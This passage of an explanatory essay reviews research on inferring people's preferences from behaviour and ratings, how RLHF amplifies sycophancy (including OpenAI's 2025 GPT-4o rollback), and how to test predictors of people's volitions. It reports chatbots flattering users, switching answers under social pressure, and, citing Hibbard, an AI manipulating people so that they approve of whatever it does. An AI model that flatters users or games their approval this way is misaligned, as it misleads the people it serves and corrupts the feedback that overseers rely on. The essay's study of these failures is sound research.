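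*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests whether a system could learn people's mistakes from data instead of relying on a list, with mixed results. Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the method needed an approximate planner that a computer could train, and the approximation reduced accuracy by far more than the learning improved it. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human bias.

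Knowing someone's bias can even make their preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person would avoid a hole whichever reward they preferred, so their behaviour would reveal nothing about that preference. An optimist would take the risk and head for the reward they preferred, revealing which one it was.

### Difficult decisions reveal more

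Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that an observer can often learn more from decisions made under uncertainty than from obvious ones. They consider a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c.

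A doctor who treats patients with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack has a c of 0.2, and so considers missing a heart attack four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. But if it is always certain whether a patient is having a heart attack, doctors with a c of 0.2 and 0.9 will make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c from such cases, no matter how many an observer sees.

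They also calculate how many uncertain decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error no greater than δ, an observer needs at most about

ln(2/δ) / (ρε)

decisions, where ρ measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 740.

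The method can also allow for some mistakes. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who knows which information she uses can still recover c. Under further conditions, the observer can do so knowing only which sets of information she might be using, but may need to see many more decisions. The observer must also know each patient's chance of a heart attack and assume that the doctor thinks correct decisions are better than incorrect ones. This assumption again rules out perfect perversity.

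People are also least consistent in close calls, as the kidney study's participants showed by changing their answers. A doctor who treats a patient with a 20% chance on Monday but not on Thursday has no single threshold for an observer to find. The observer would need enough difficult cases and a model of how the doctor's decisions vary.

### Can a system separate goals from beliefs?

Ben might also have eaten the cake because he thought it was sugar-free. In that case, he didn't lack willpower and was only mistaken about the ingredients. To learn what he wants, a system has to separate his goals from his beliefs, but it can't observe either one directly.

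Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in the standard model. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, behaviour provides ten independent numbers, but the person's goals, beliefs and patience involve 211 unknowns. Researchers have to assume some of these to estimate the others. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, then estimate their goals. When they know the goal, they can estimate the beliefs instead. In a 2025 study, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win and inferred how the players thought serve direction affected their chances.

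Beliefs about other people also make preferences harder to infer from behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses games to infer what language models prefer and how imperfectly they plan. It points out that the value of an action can depend on what the player expects a partner to do, even if the player's preferences stay the same. Someone who refuses to share may be selfish, or may expect their partner to cheat.

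A deeper problem is that many goals contain beliefs. Fred wanted a diamond and was wrong about which box it was in, so his friend could correct his belief without changing his goal. But suppose a mother wants her son to become a doctor because she thinks medicine is a secure career, that security will make him happy, and that a good parent steers her children towards happiness. A system that corrected her beliefs one by one might remove her wish for him to be a doctor, then her emphasis on security, and perhaps her idea of what parents owe their children. If it continued, little might remain except biological drives such as hunger and attachment, which hardly amount to her values.

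The system would have to stop somewhere, and behaviour does not show where. A reasonable reply is that the separation only needs to be good enough for the decision at hand. Ben would keep most of his goals if he learned what was in the cake. The problem is worse for someone who has built his life around a false theory, because there may be no single answer to what he would want without it. A proposal such as CEV, which is based on what people would want if they knew more, needs to handle both cases.

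### Where could the assumptions come from?

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Nearly all of Ben's friends would say that he wants to lose weight and likes cake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share normative assumptions. If a developer could give a machine the same assumptions, it could interpret Ben about as well as his friends do, which may be enough for many practical purposes.

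But people can share a false assumption. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, readers and observers largely agreed about what makes an applicant likeable, and both groups were wrong. Shared assumptions are probably most reliable for familiar mistakes with visible results, such as going to a shop that has closed. They are less reliable when people disagree about whether something is a mistake, as they might about a man giving most of his income to a church.

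Another possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Doing this with a human brain would require knowing what each part of it represents.

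It is much easier to ask Alice whether she wanted to win, or to ask Ben whether he knew what was in the cake and whether he regrets eating it. But speaking is also behaviour, so adding Ben's statements to the data does not by itself get around the proof. The Ben who has no goals may have another fixed rule, to say "I'm on a diet" when someone offers him cake. His words help only if the system assumes that people usually have some idea of what they want and try to say it.

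That assumption brings back the problems with self-report. Ben may say he is dieting because he wants to look disciplined. His regret may depend on how someone phrases the question, and he may not know why he took the cake. Some statements are more reliable than others, though. A report that he thought the cake was sugar-free would be better evidence than an explanation of why he gave in.

Recent methods rely on statements in different ways. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to estimate a reward function from either people's comparisons between actions or the actions they choose. It notes that comparisons do not generally identify a unique reward unless the researcher already knows the reward for some reference action. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids modelling the planner and trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, but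 the training examples must come from people whose rewards are already known. An experimenter can set those rewards by giving people a task, such as collecting points in a game. To find out the rewards for things people want in their own lives, researchers would probably have to ask them.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) combines the two sources more directly. A user compares two examples of behaviour, and the system learns from both the choice and the user's reasons for it. The reasons could help a lot when a choice has several possible explanations. But they are the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson found least reliable, so a developer should check them against the user's further choices.

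Combining statements and behaviour helps most when the two would go wrong for different reasons. If Ben tells his colleagues he is dieting and orders a salad in front of them, he may be doing both to impress them. If he also walks the long way home to avoid the bakery when nobody is watching, it is much more likely that he wants to lose weight.

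## What do AI systems learn when they are trained on people's stated preferences?

Chatbot developers mostly collect stated preferences by asking raters which of two answers is better. A preference model learns from these choices, including the mistaken ones, and then guides the chatbot's training. How much harm the mistakes do depends on whether they are random or tend in the same direction.

### How choices become scores

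A preference model gives each answer a score, r. Most developers use a rule named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. During training, the computer adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The rule also works in reverse. If a share P of raters prefers A, then

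r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his restaurant can't fail, although his figures show it losing money. Answer A points out the losses, and answer B congratulates him. If 80% of raters would choose A after judging carefully, A's score should be higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

Now suppose that raters click the wrong button a fifth of the time. A keeps four-fifths of its own votes and gains a fifth of B's:

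0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A still wins. But suppose raters click accurately and enjoy flattery, which adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing B. The log-odds of choosing A fall to 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and only about 35% of raters choose it.

| Raters | A's lead in log-odds | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 1.39 | 80% |
| Click the wrong button a fifth of the time | 0.75 | 68% |
| Favour flattery | −0.61 | 35% |

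In the last case, the preference model scores the congratulations above the warning, and more ratings would not correct the ranking. Increasing the number of raters from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the margin of error on the 35% from about nine percentage points to about one, which would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

Random errors still increase the number of ratings needed, because they shrink the difference the model has to detect. If a fifth of clicks are wrong, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many ratings to tell which of two closely matched answers people prefer.

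Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the harm from wrong labels by swapping labels in a public set of about 160,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Swapping 10% at random lowered a small preference model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the model's scores for better and worse answers halved once Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels. For a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%.

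The small model also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Length is an easy pattern to learn, which may be why the model still learns it when noise hides subtler ones. Random errors by raters can therefore bias a preference model.

Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many were wrong. When Wu swapped a random 30% of the labels, the small model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. When Wu instead swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, where raters are most likely to be unsure, it ranked 40% of test pairs differently.

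### How consistent are raters?

Agreement between raters varies widely with the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas reached the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they rarely took opposite sides. In most disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other didn't.

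Raters seem to struggle most when they judge on someone else's behalf. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports 94% agreement on ordinary prompts but 40% on prompts personalised to a particular user, although the 40% figure is very uncertain because the sample was so small. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that high agreement was a significant challenge even with expert raters who were offered $250 an hour.

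People sometimes contradict their own earlier preferences, which differences in taste between raters can't explain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in which they had originally preferred one answer. They preferred the same answer again 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Random guessing would have matched the original choice less than 50% of the time, because people could also say that the answers were about the same.

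In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar inconsistency in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations in which people scored answers out of 100. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which makes it hard to tell what preference, if any, the scores reflect.

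Wording also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, another dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing, and 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a more technical version of it at 0.

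Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is partly systematic. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But some of this pattern could come from the scale itself, because someone who rates almost every request close to 100 will look very consistent, however little thought she gives them. Consistency also doesn't make the stricter raters right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better preference model.

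### Length, confidence and safety

Raters can also consistently reward features they never mention. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used the PRISM dataset to compare what 1,396 people said they wanted from a chatbot with how they rated about 29,000 answers. People said helpfulness and factual accuracy mattered most, scoring their importance at about 90 out of 100. Yet their ratings of the answers were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal language as with text-based measures of the qualities they had named.

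This doesn't show that people were wrong about their priorities. A computer can easily count words, but it can't judge from a few textual features whether an answer is informative. When the researchers instead measured the same qualities by other participants' perceptions of each chatbot, people did tend to favour chatbots strong on the qualities they had prioritised.

The evidence on length is mixed. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers were only about three words longer on average than the rejected ones. A longer answer may also be the better choice because it contains more useful information. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compared medical answers on both length and safety, found a more worrying pattern. The preferred answers were longer but tended to do worse on the criteria most important for safety.

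Confidence may also mislead raters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* cites an earlier finding that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that raters may prefer confident, conversational or emoji-filled answers even when those answers are not better informed. The paper did not measure this effect, but it predicts that such biases will be hard to remove while collecting ratings.

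### Would raters notice a switched answer?

Wu also tested people rating chatbot answers for choice blindness, which earlier researchers had demonstrated with photographs and jam. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, they saw the answer they had selected on a new page and had to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, as if they had selected it.

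People pointed out that the wrong answer was on the screen in only 9% of the 200 written justifications, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One person had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

Some raters noticed more than they said. When responses to a questionnaire at the end are included, 40% of raters showed some awareness of the swaps. Others wrote justifications that fitted their original choice better than the answer they were shown. Wu argues that unreported awareness makes no difference to developers, because a rater who keeps quiet produces the same faulty data as one who doesn't notice.

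Ordinary rating websites don't swap raters' choices, so the experiment doesn't suggest that 91% of ratings are wrong. Developers train on the rater's original click, which may have been a sound judgement. The experiment does give them more reason to distrust written justifications, because those for swapped choices were no different in length or timing from those for real ones. It also suggests that many raters hold their preferences too weakly, or remember them too poorly, to catch an error in the records.

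### Sycophancy

The flattering answer about the restaurant is an example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false or unwise. Several studies have found that sycophancy increases after training on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a modest bias among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot.

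Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores while penalising it for straying too far from how it behaved before. In the ideal case, this gives each answer y a new probability of

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(β r(y))

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that the chatbot originally congratulates the restaurant owner 10% of the time and warns him 90% of the time. The biased raters have given the congratulations a lead of 0.61. With β at 1, the chatbot will congratulate him 17% of the time, and with β at 5, about 70%. If it never congratulated him to begin with, training would have nothing to amplify.

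Real raters compare many answers, so Shapira and colleagues define bias as the average log-odds of preferring an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if agreement wins nine comparisons with 60% of the vote each but loses the tenth with only 1%, the average is slightly negative. Raters' strong rejection of the worst flattery can therefore offset their mild liking for the rest.

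Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating several answers and choosing the one with the highest score increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on preferences can therefore teach a chatbot to correct people as well as to flatter them, and the scores favoured correction more often in this test.

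A rater may reward a false answer because agreement seems kinder or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, but they did not test this. The restaurant owner, for example, is more likely than a stranger to enjoy the congratulations.

The buttons under ChatGPT's answers collect this kind of rating. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.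 OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI had repeated a measurement without checking whether it was valid. It released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

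Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy can persist in the most advanced systems. Wu asked AI models to choose between two answers, then told them, "I think you should reconsider." Across 13 models, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time, though the models had received no new argument that might have justified switching. They were not the strongest models available in late 2026, so newer ones may switch less often.

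### Remedies for random error

The simplest way to reduce random error is to collect more ratings and average them. Developers can also look for careless raters, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes doing this by giving raters the same comparison twice and checking whether their answers match. In its analysis, this often works better than comparing their answers with an expert's, particularly when opinion is almost evenly divided. But the check can't detect bias, because a rater who always prefers flattery will give the same answer both times.

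Another approach is to keep only strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often changed their minds about "slightly better" answers, so it used only the 291 comparisons with a clear winner. Its preference model predicted 72.8% of these choices, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without special training. But discarding close calls can discard the most informative comparisons.

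Written rules can help raters apply the same standard. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether chatbot answers broke a specific written rule, and pairs of raters agreed 89% of the time. The study didn't have the same people judge answers without rules, so it can't show how much the rules helped. Raters may also agree because they consistently apply a bad rule.

### Remedies for bias

A written standard might also reduce bias, since raters who award points for accuracy and clarity are not asked to award any for length. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a checklist captures quality in *JudgmentBench*. They had an AI model write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys scored some documents against detailed checklists and made simple comparisons between others.

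The comparisons recovered the intended order much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the checklists, and took less than half the time. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons favoured the better document 67% of the time and checklists 54%. This is serious evidence against checklists, but if the better documents also looked longer or more polished, the attorneys may have partly rewarded appearance. Yang and colleagues note that a rater's overall impression can influence checklist scores too. A checklist also ignores any quality its author forgot, just as Yudkowsky's machine with ten of humanity's 245 values ignores the rest.

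The reasons people give for their ratings may not reveal the biases in them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people's reasons reflected the qualities they perceived in an answer more than its measurable features. Someone who says she chose an answer because it was helpful may be right about her impression but unaware that the answer's neat headings contributed to it. Requests for specific changes were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. A developer might therefore learn more by asking people what they would change about an answer than by asking why they chose it.

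Giving raters more time has less support. The attorneys' checklists took longer and did worse, and participants in the kidney study spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. Wu recommends making raters state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this. Asking people for ratings after they have seen the results is more promising, as Liang and colleagues found with their shopping assistant, because they then have new information. The restaurant owner, for example, may regret his thumbs-up after seeing another month's accounts.

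AI judges could replace human raters or check their work, and are often more consistent. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, nearly twice the rate for people. But AI judges can share a bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users were about evenly split between answers that drew on their personal information and answers that didn't. When the researchers told the chatbot to personalise as much as possible, 49% preferred the answer without personal information and 35% the answer with it. AI judges chose the personalised answers substantially more often than the users did. An AI judge that gives in to pressure would also be a poor check on sycophancy.

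Developers can instead subtract the bias directly. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering an answer's score by a penalty, λ, whenever it agrees with a false belief:

r_corrected = r − λ

In the restaurant example, a penalty of 0.61 would cancel the advantage that flattery gave the congratulations. The chatbot would still congratulate the owner 10% of the time, as it did before training, because the method only prevents an increase. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained chatbot least. They did not test the method, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

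The penalty requires developers to know which beliefs are false. They can look up the answer to a trivia question, but the restaurant owner's forecast is harder to check, and someone deciding whether to leave a marriage may hold no belief that anyone could mark true or false. Developers would have to estimate raters' bias on questions with known answers and hope the bias is similar on the questions they can't check.

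## Why test a predictor of volitions on people living now, and how?

A developer who wants to correct raters' bias has to measure it on questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over to other questions. Similar reasoning supports testing a predictor of volitions, which is a model that takes information about a person and forecasts what that person wants, in a form that someone can check. Researchers can at least partly check what Fred wants this week, but nobody can check what he would want after decades of study. The argument is that if a system is wrong about what he wants this week, nobody should trust its forecast of what he would want after all that study.

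### Where the idea comes from

Nobody appears to have set out the whole proposal in one place. Its main pieces come from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on CEV, and the closest he comes to stating it is an aside. He writes that if human judgement depends on some power of the brain that no machine can match, the attempt to construct CEV will "fail early, visibly, and harmlessly" when the system detects that it can't predict human moral judgements. He adds a stranger case, in which the system learns to predict people and then predicts that they wouldn't want a machine without a soul to predict them.

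The aside implies a test, because a system could detect this failure only by comparing its predictions with real judgements. But Yudkowsky doesn't say whose judgements, how many, or how accurate the predictions must be. He also expected a well-designed system to fail in this way without any special code. A badly designed system might not detect or report its errors, so it would be safer for someone else to run the test.

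Yudkowsky is more explicit about checking in general. His rule is to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". Programmers should verify, before starting an AI they couldn't stop, that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the rule to predictions about individuals. If he did, the system would have to meet the demanding standard of predicting what people want better than other people can.

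Yudkowsky also considered a check at the end of the process, in which the programmers would appoint a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the future that the AI would bring about and answer only yes or no. He was unsure about this idea because a judge from the present might veto a good future for bad reasons. Someone from America in 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky was certain that something about the future would horrify us too.

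In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI has let infants develop in their own way instead of growing into ordinary people. The Last Judge sees the infants' grieving parents, reads wise philosophical arguments for the policy, and must decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky did not expect this future, but he admitted that he wouldn't get ten out of ten such decisions right. He left open whether an AI would need a Last Judge at all.

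The Last Judge would give a single answer about the end result, and there would be no known correct answer to compare it with. A test on living people can include thousands of small questions whose answers researchers can find out, so it can show where a system goes wrong. Researchers can also run it before the system has any power.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) argues that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, so an AI should learn them statistically. Statisticians usually judge a model by how well it predicts new cases, which makes testing on people a natural next step. Hibbard also devotes a chapter to testing AI systems, including the problem of what a tested system will do in the real world.

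When Tarleton restated the case for CEV in 2010, he described several parts of it as underspecified. Two years later, Muehlhauser and Helm asked which method of extrapolation to use, and why. Testing candidate methods on living people could eliminate some of the wrong ones, though it wouldn't identify the right one. There may be time to do this, since Arbital advises against attempting CEV with the first advanced AI and suggests starting with one that carries out limited tasks.

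### Does failure on present people disqualify a system?

The argument for the test has four steps:

1. What people say about their wants is unreliable, so a system can't simply act on it.
2. Nobody can observe what people would want if they were wiser or better informed.
3. Researchers can partly observe what people want now.
4. If a system fails on questions that people can check, they shouldn't trust it on questions that they can't.

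The evidence supports the first step more for some reports than for others. People are poor at explaining their choices and forecasting their own generosity, but participants in the kidney study gave their usual answer to the easy questions at least 99% of the time. Behavioural scientists have long found that people routinely answer questions on which they have no real opinion, and they call these answers "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues cite this finding and argue that developers should check whether someone has a stable preference before tailoring a model to it.

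The argument works only if people's reports of what they want are too unreliable for a system to obey but reliable enough, in selected cases, to expose a bad predictor. If every report were worthless, researchers would have much less to compare a prediction with.

Researchers can test a prediction of what someone wants if it doesn't extrapolate too far. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes a person's will as their considered preferences for some futures over others, and points out that nobody can observe all of it. Researchers can infer some of the rest. For example, someone who agrees that dogs are man's best friend, and that nobody should harm people's friends, probably also agrees that nobody should harm dogs. Researchers can check this by asking, but they can't check what the same person would think about dogs after a century of reflection.

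*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* also distinguishes wants by how long they last. The view that killing people is bad usually lasts across generations, while other views change within a lifetime. This limits the third step, because a researcher can't fairly score a forecast against a want that disappeared between the forecast and the check.

The fourth step is the most important. An extrapolation starts with a model of the person as they are now, then adds knowledge or time to think. If the model is wrong about Fred today, the extrapolation starts from an inaccurate description of him.

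A critic could reply that some distant forecasts are easier than near ones. A meteorologist in London can't say whether it will rain on 14 July next year, but knows that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a system might fail to predict whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow but correctly predict that he would never want an AI to turn him into paperclips. CEV would act only on wishes that cohere across many people, so errors about individuals might cancel out.

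The critic is right that a system shouldn't fail a test because it can't predict something unpredictable. A meteorologist who gives a July day a 50% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if it rains, but one who confidently forecasts snow probably has. We should therefore trust a system less when it is confidently wrong, or when a simple method does better on the kinds of questions the system will later have to answer. Errors about individuals cancel out only if they are random, and a system that treated people's enjoyment of flattery as a considered wish could make the same mistake about almost everyone.

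A test on people living now can eliminate bad predictors, but passing it is much weaker evidence than failing it. Shulman and colleagues warned that a machine with harmless motives in its early stages may become catastrophic as its knowledge, abilities and incentives change. Whether passing is any evidence that a predictor gets extrapolated wants right is a separate question.

### How to run the test

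Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 people who played no part in building the system. Each gives an interview about their life and answers 100 questions about what they want. A week later, they answer 50 more. The system receives each person's interview and first 100 answers, and has to forecast the other 50.

The later questions must be new to the system. If someone already mentioned the answer in the interview, the system only has to copy it. A language model may also have been trained on the results of any published survey, so the developer should write new questions.

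Testing a predictor on new people can still make it look better than it is if they resemble the people it was developed on. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network worked on photographs kept back from training but failed on a further set taken in the same forest. The original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Similarly, a predictor developed and tested only on American students could pass by learning what American students tend to say. The developer should therefore keep back whole groups, such as everyone from one country or everyone over 60, as well as individuals.

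The system should submit its forecasts to an independent organisation before the participants answer, so that the developer cannot revise them afterwards or quietly drop the questions the system predicted badly. Participants should not see the forecasts before answering, because people may behave differently if they know a machine has predicted what they will do.

The system must also be unable to influence the participants in the meantime. A shopping assistant that predicts a customer will want a television could make the prediction come true by talking her into wanting one. Hibbard discusses a related problem, which he calls corrupting the reward generator. An AI rewarded for human approval may change people so that they approve of whatever it does. To address this, he proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time, which could be before the AI had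 affected them.

### Simple rivals

A predictor's score means little until researchers compare it with the scores of simpler methods. The simplest is to always guess the most common answer. Others are to guess the most common answer among people of the same age and country, or to use a short formula that combines a few of the person's earlier answers. Yudkowsky's rule would also require comparisons with human predictors, such as a close friend or the participants themselves. Human predictors can be hard to beat, because even strangers can predict well from little information. In one of Epley and Dunning's studies, strangers given five facts about each student were almost as accurate as the students themselves at predicting whether the students would vote.

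In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), twenty people each made ten predictions about which of two options a user would choose, given that the user preferred one value to another. The researchers chose this sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They mainly wanted to know whether people could tell which option embodied the preferred value. This is a sensible check on the questions, but it doesn't show that people's real choices follow the values they state.

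Someone who knows which of two answers is more popular can guess with better than 50% accuracy. If 60% of people prefer one option, always guessing that option is right 60% of the time, without any knowledge of the individual. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system with 68% accuracy from this baseline, a developer would need about 290 predictions, or about 4,700 if the system's accuracy were only 62%. Both figures assume that the predictions are independent, so a developer who asks each participant many questions will need more.

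### Knowing when not to guess

The system should also say how sure it is. Forecasts are well calibrated if the things a system gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One common way to reward good probabilities is the Brier score, which for questions with two possible answers is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the system gave to its chosen answer, and o is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. The table applies this to three forecasters.

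| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses the most common answer | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Calibrated system | 68% | 68% | 0.218 |
| Overconfident system | 90% | 68% | 0.266 |

The overconfident system picks the right answer more often than the first forecaster but gets a worse score. That seems fair if someone is going to act on its answers, because they would treat 90% confidence as a 90% chance of being right.

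Some wants are too unpredictable or contradictory to forecast. In such cases, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to shut down safely, instead of guessing. A test can similarly let the system decline to answer, provided the researchers report how often it does. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) also recommends that algorithms account for their uncertainty about what our better selves would want.

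Some mistakes also matter more than others. Yudkowsky thought that an AI should need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about, and should be "conservative about saying 'yes'". Researchers should therefore separately count cases where a system predicted people would welcome something they turned out to hate. Two systems with the same overall accuracy could differ greatly in how often they make this mistake.

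### What counts as a correct prediction?

Suppose Nadia has a job offer in another city. She tells a researcher that she wants to accept it, partly because she believes an excellent school is near the office, but that school closed last month. The researcher could score a prediction of what Nadia wants against at least five observations.

| Criterion | What the researcher records | How it could mislead |
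|---|---|---|
| A repeated answer | Nadia says next week whether she wants the job | She may still believe the school is open |
| An action | She accepts the job or turns it down | She may act on the same mistake, or need the money |
| Later satisfaction | She rates her life after a year in the job | She never experiences the alternative |
| An answer after correction | She learns about the school and answers again | She may have other false beliefs |
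| Endorsement | She sees the prediction and says whether it is right | She may agree too easily |

Nadia's repeated answer is the easiest criterion to collect, and it shows how consistent she is. But a predictor scored on what people say learns to reproduce their errors. In Epley and Dunning's daffodil study, a system that predicted "yes" for everyone would have scored 83% against the students' statements and 43% against their purchases. A system that predicted "no" for everyone would have scored 17% and 57%. Researchers who used only the statements would choose the first system, although the second better predicted what students did.

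Actions have different faults as a test, since people can act against their own volition. Yudkowsky describes a man named Fred who has decided to murder Steve and claims that he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, yet a system scored on predicting actions would be rewarded for predicting the murder.

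*A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* considers how to distinguish what people prefer now from their volitions, and calls this a neglected area of research. One of its suggestions is to assume that the preferences people state are closer to their volitions than the preferences a system infers from their behaviour. This would help with Ben, who says he is on a diet and eats the cake, but not with Fred, who would say he wants Steve dead. It would also favour the students' flattering forecasts about the daffodils.

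If Nadia waits a year for the results, she will know whether she likes the job and how her children have settled, neither of which she knew when she chose. She still won't know how she would have felt had she stayed, and she may have got used to a life she would once have rejected. This criterion also fails if the system can hide the outcome from her, as in Soares's story about the operator who believes his friend is safe.

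### Correcting a mistake and asking again

The answer a person gives after being corrected comes closest to what Yudkowsky meant by volition in the example of the two boxes. The system would forecast what Nadia will say once she knows about the school, using only information collected before she learned of it. Some participants should answer twice without any correction, because people sometimes change their answers anyway. The researcher should also present the new fact neutrally. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer pressed people who resisted, and a second answer given under that kind of pressure may just show that someone wanted the conversation to end.

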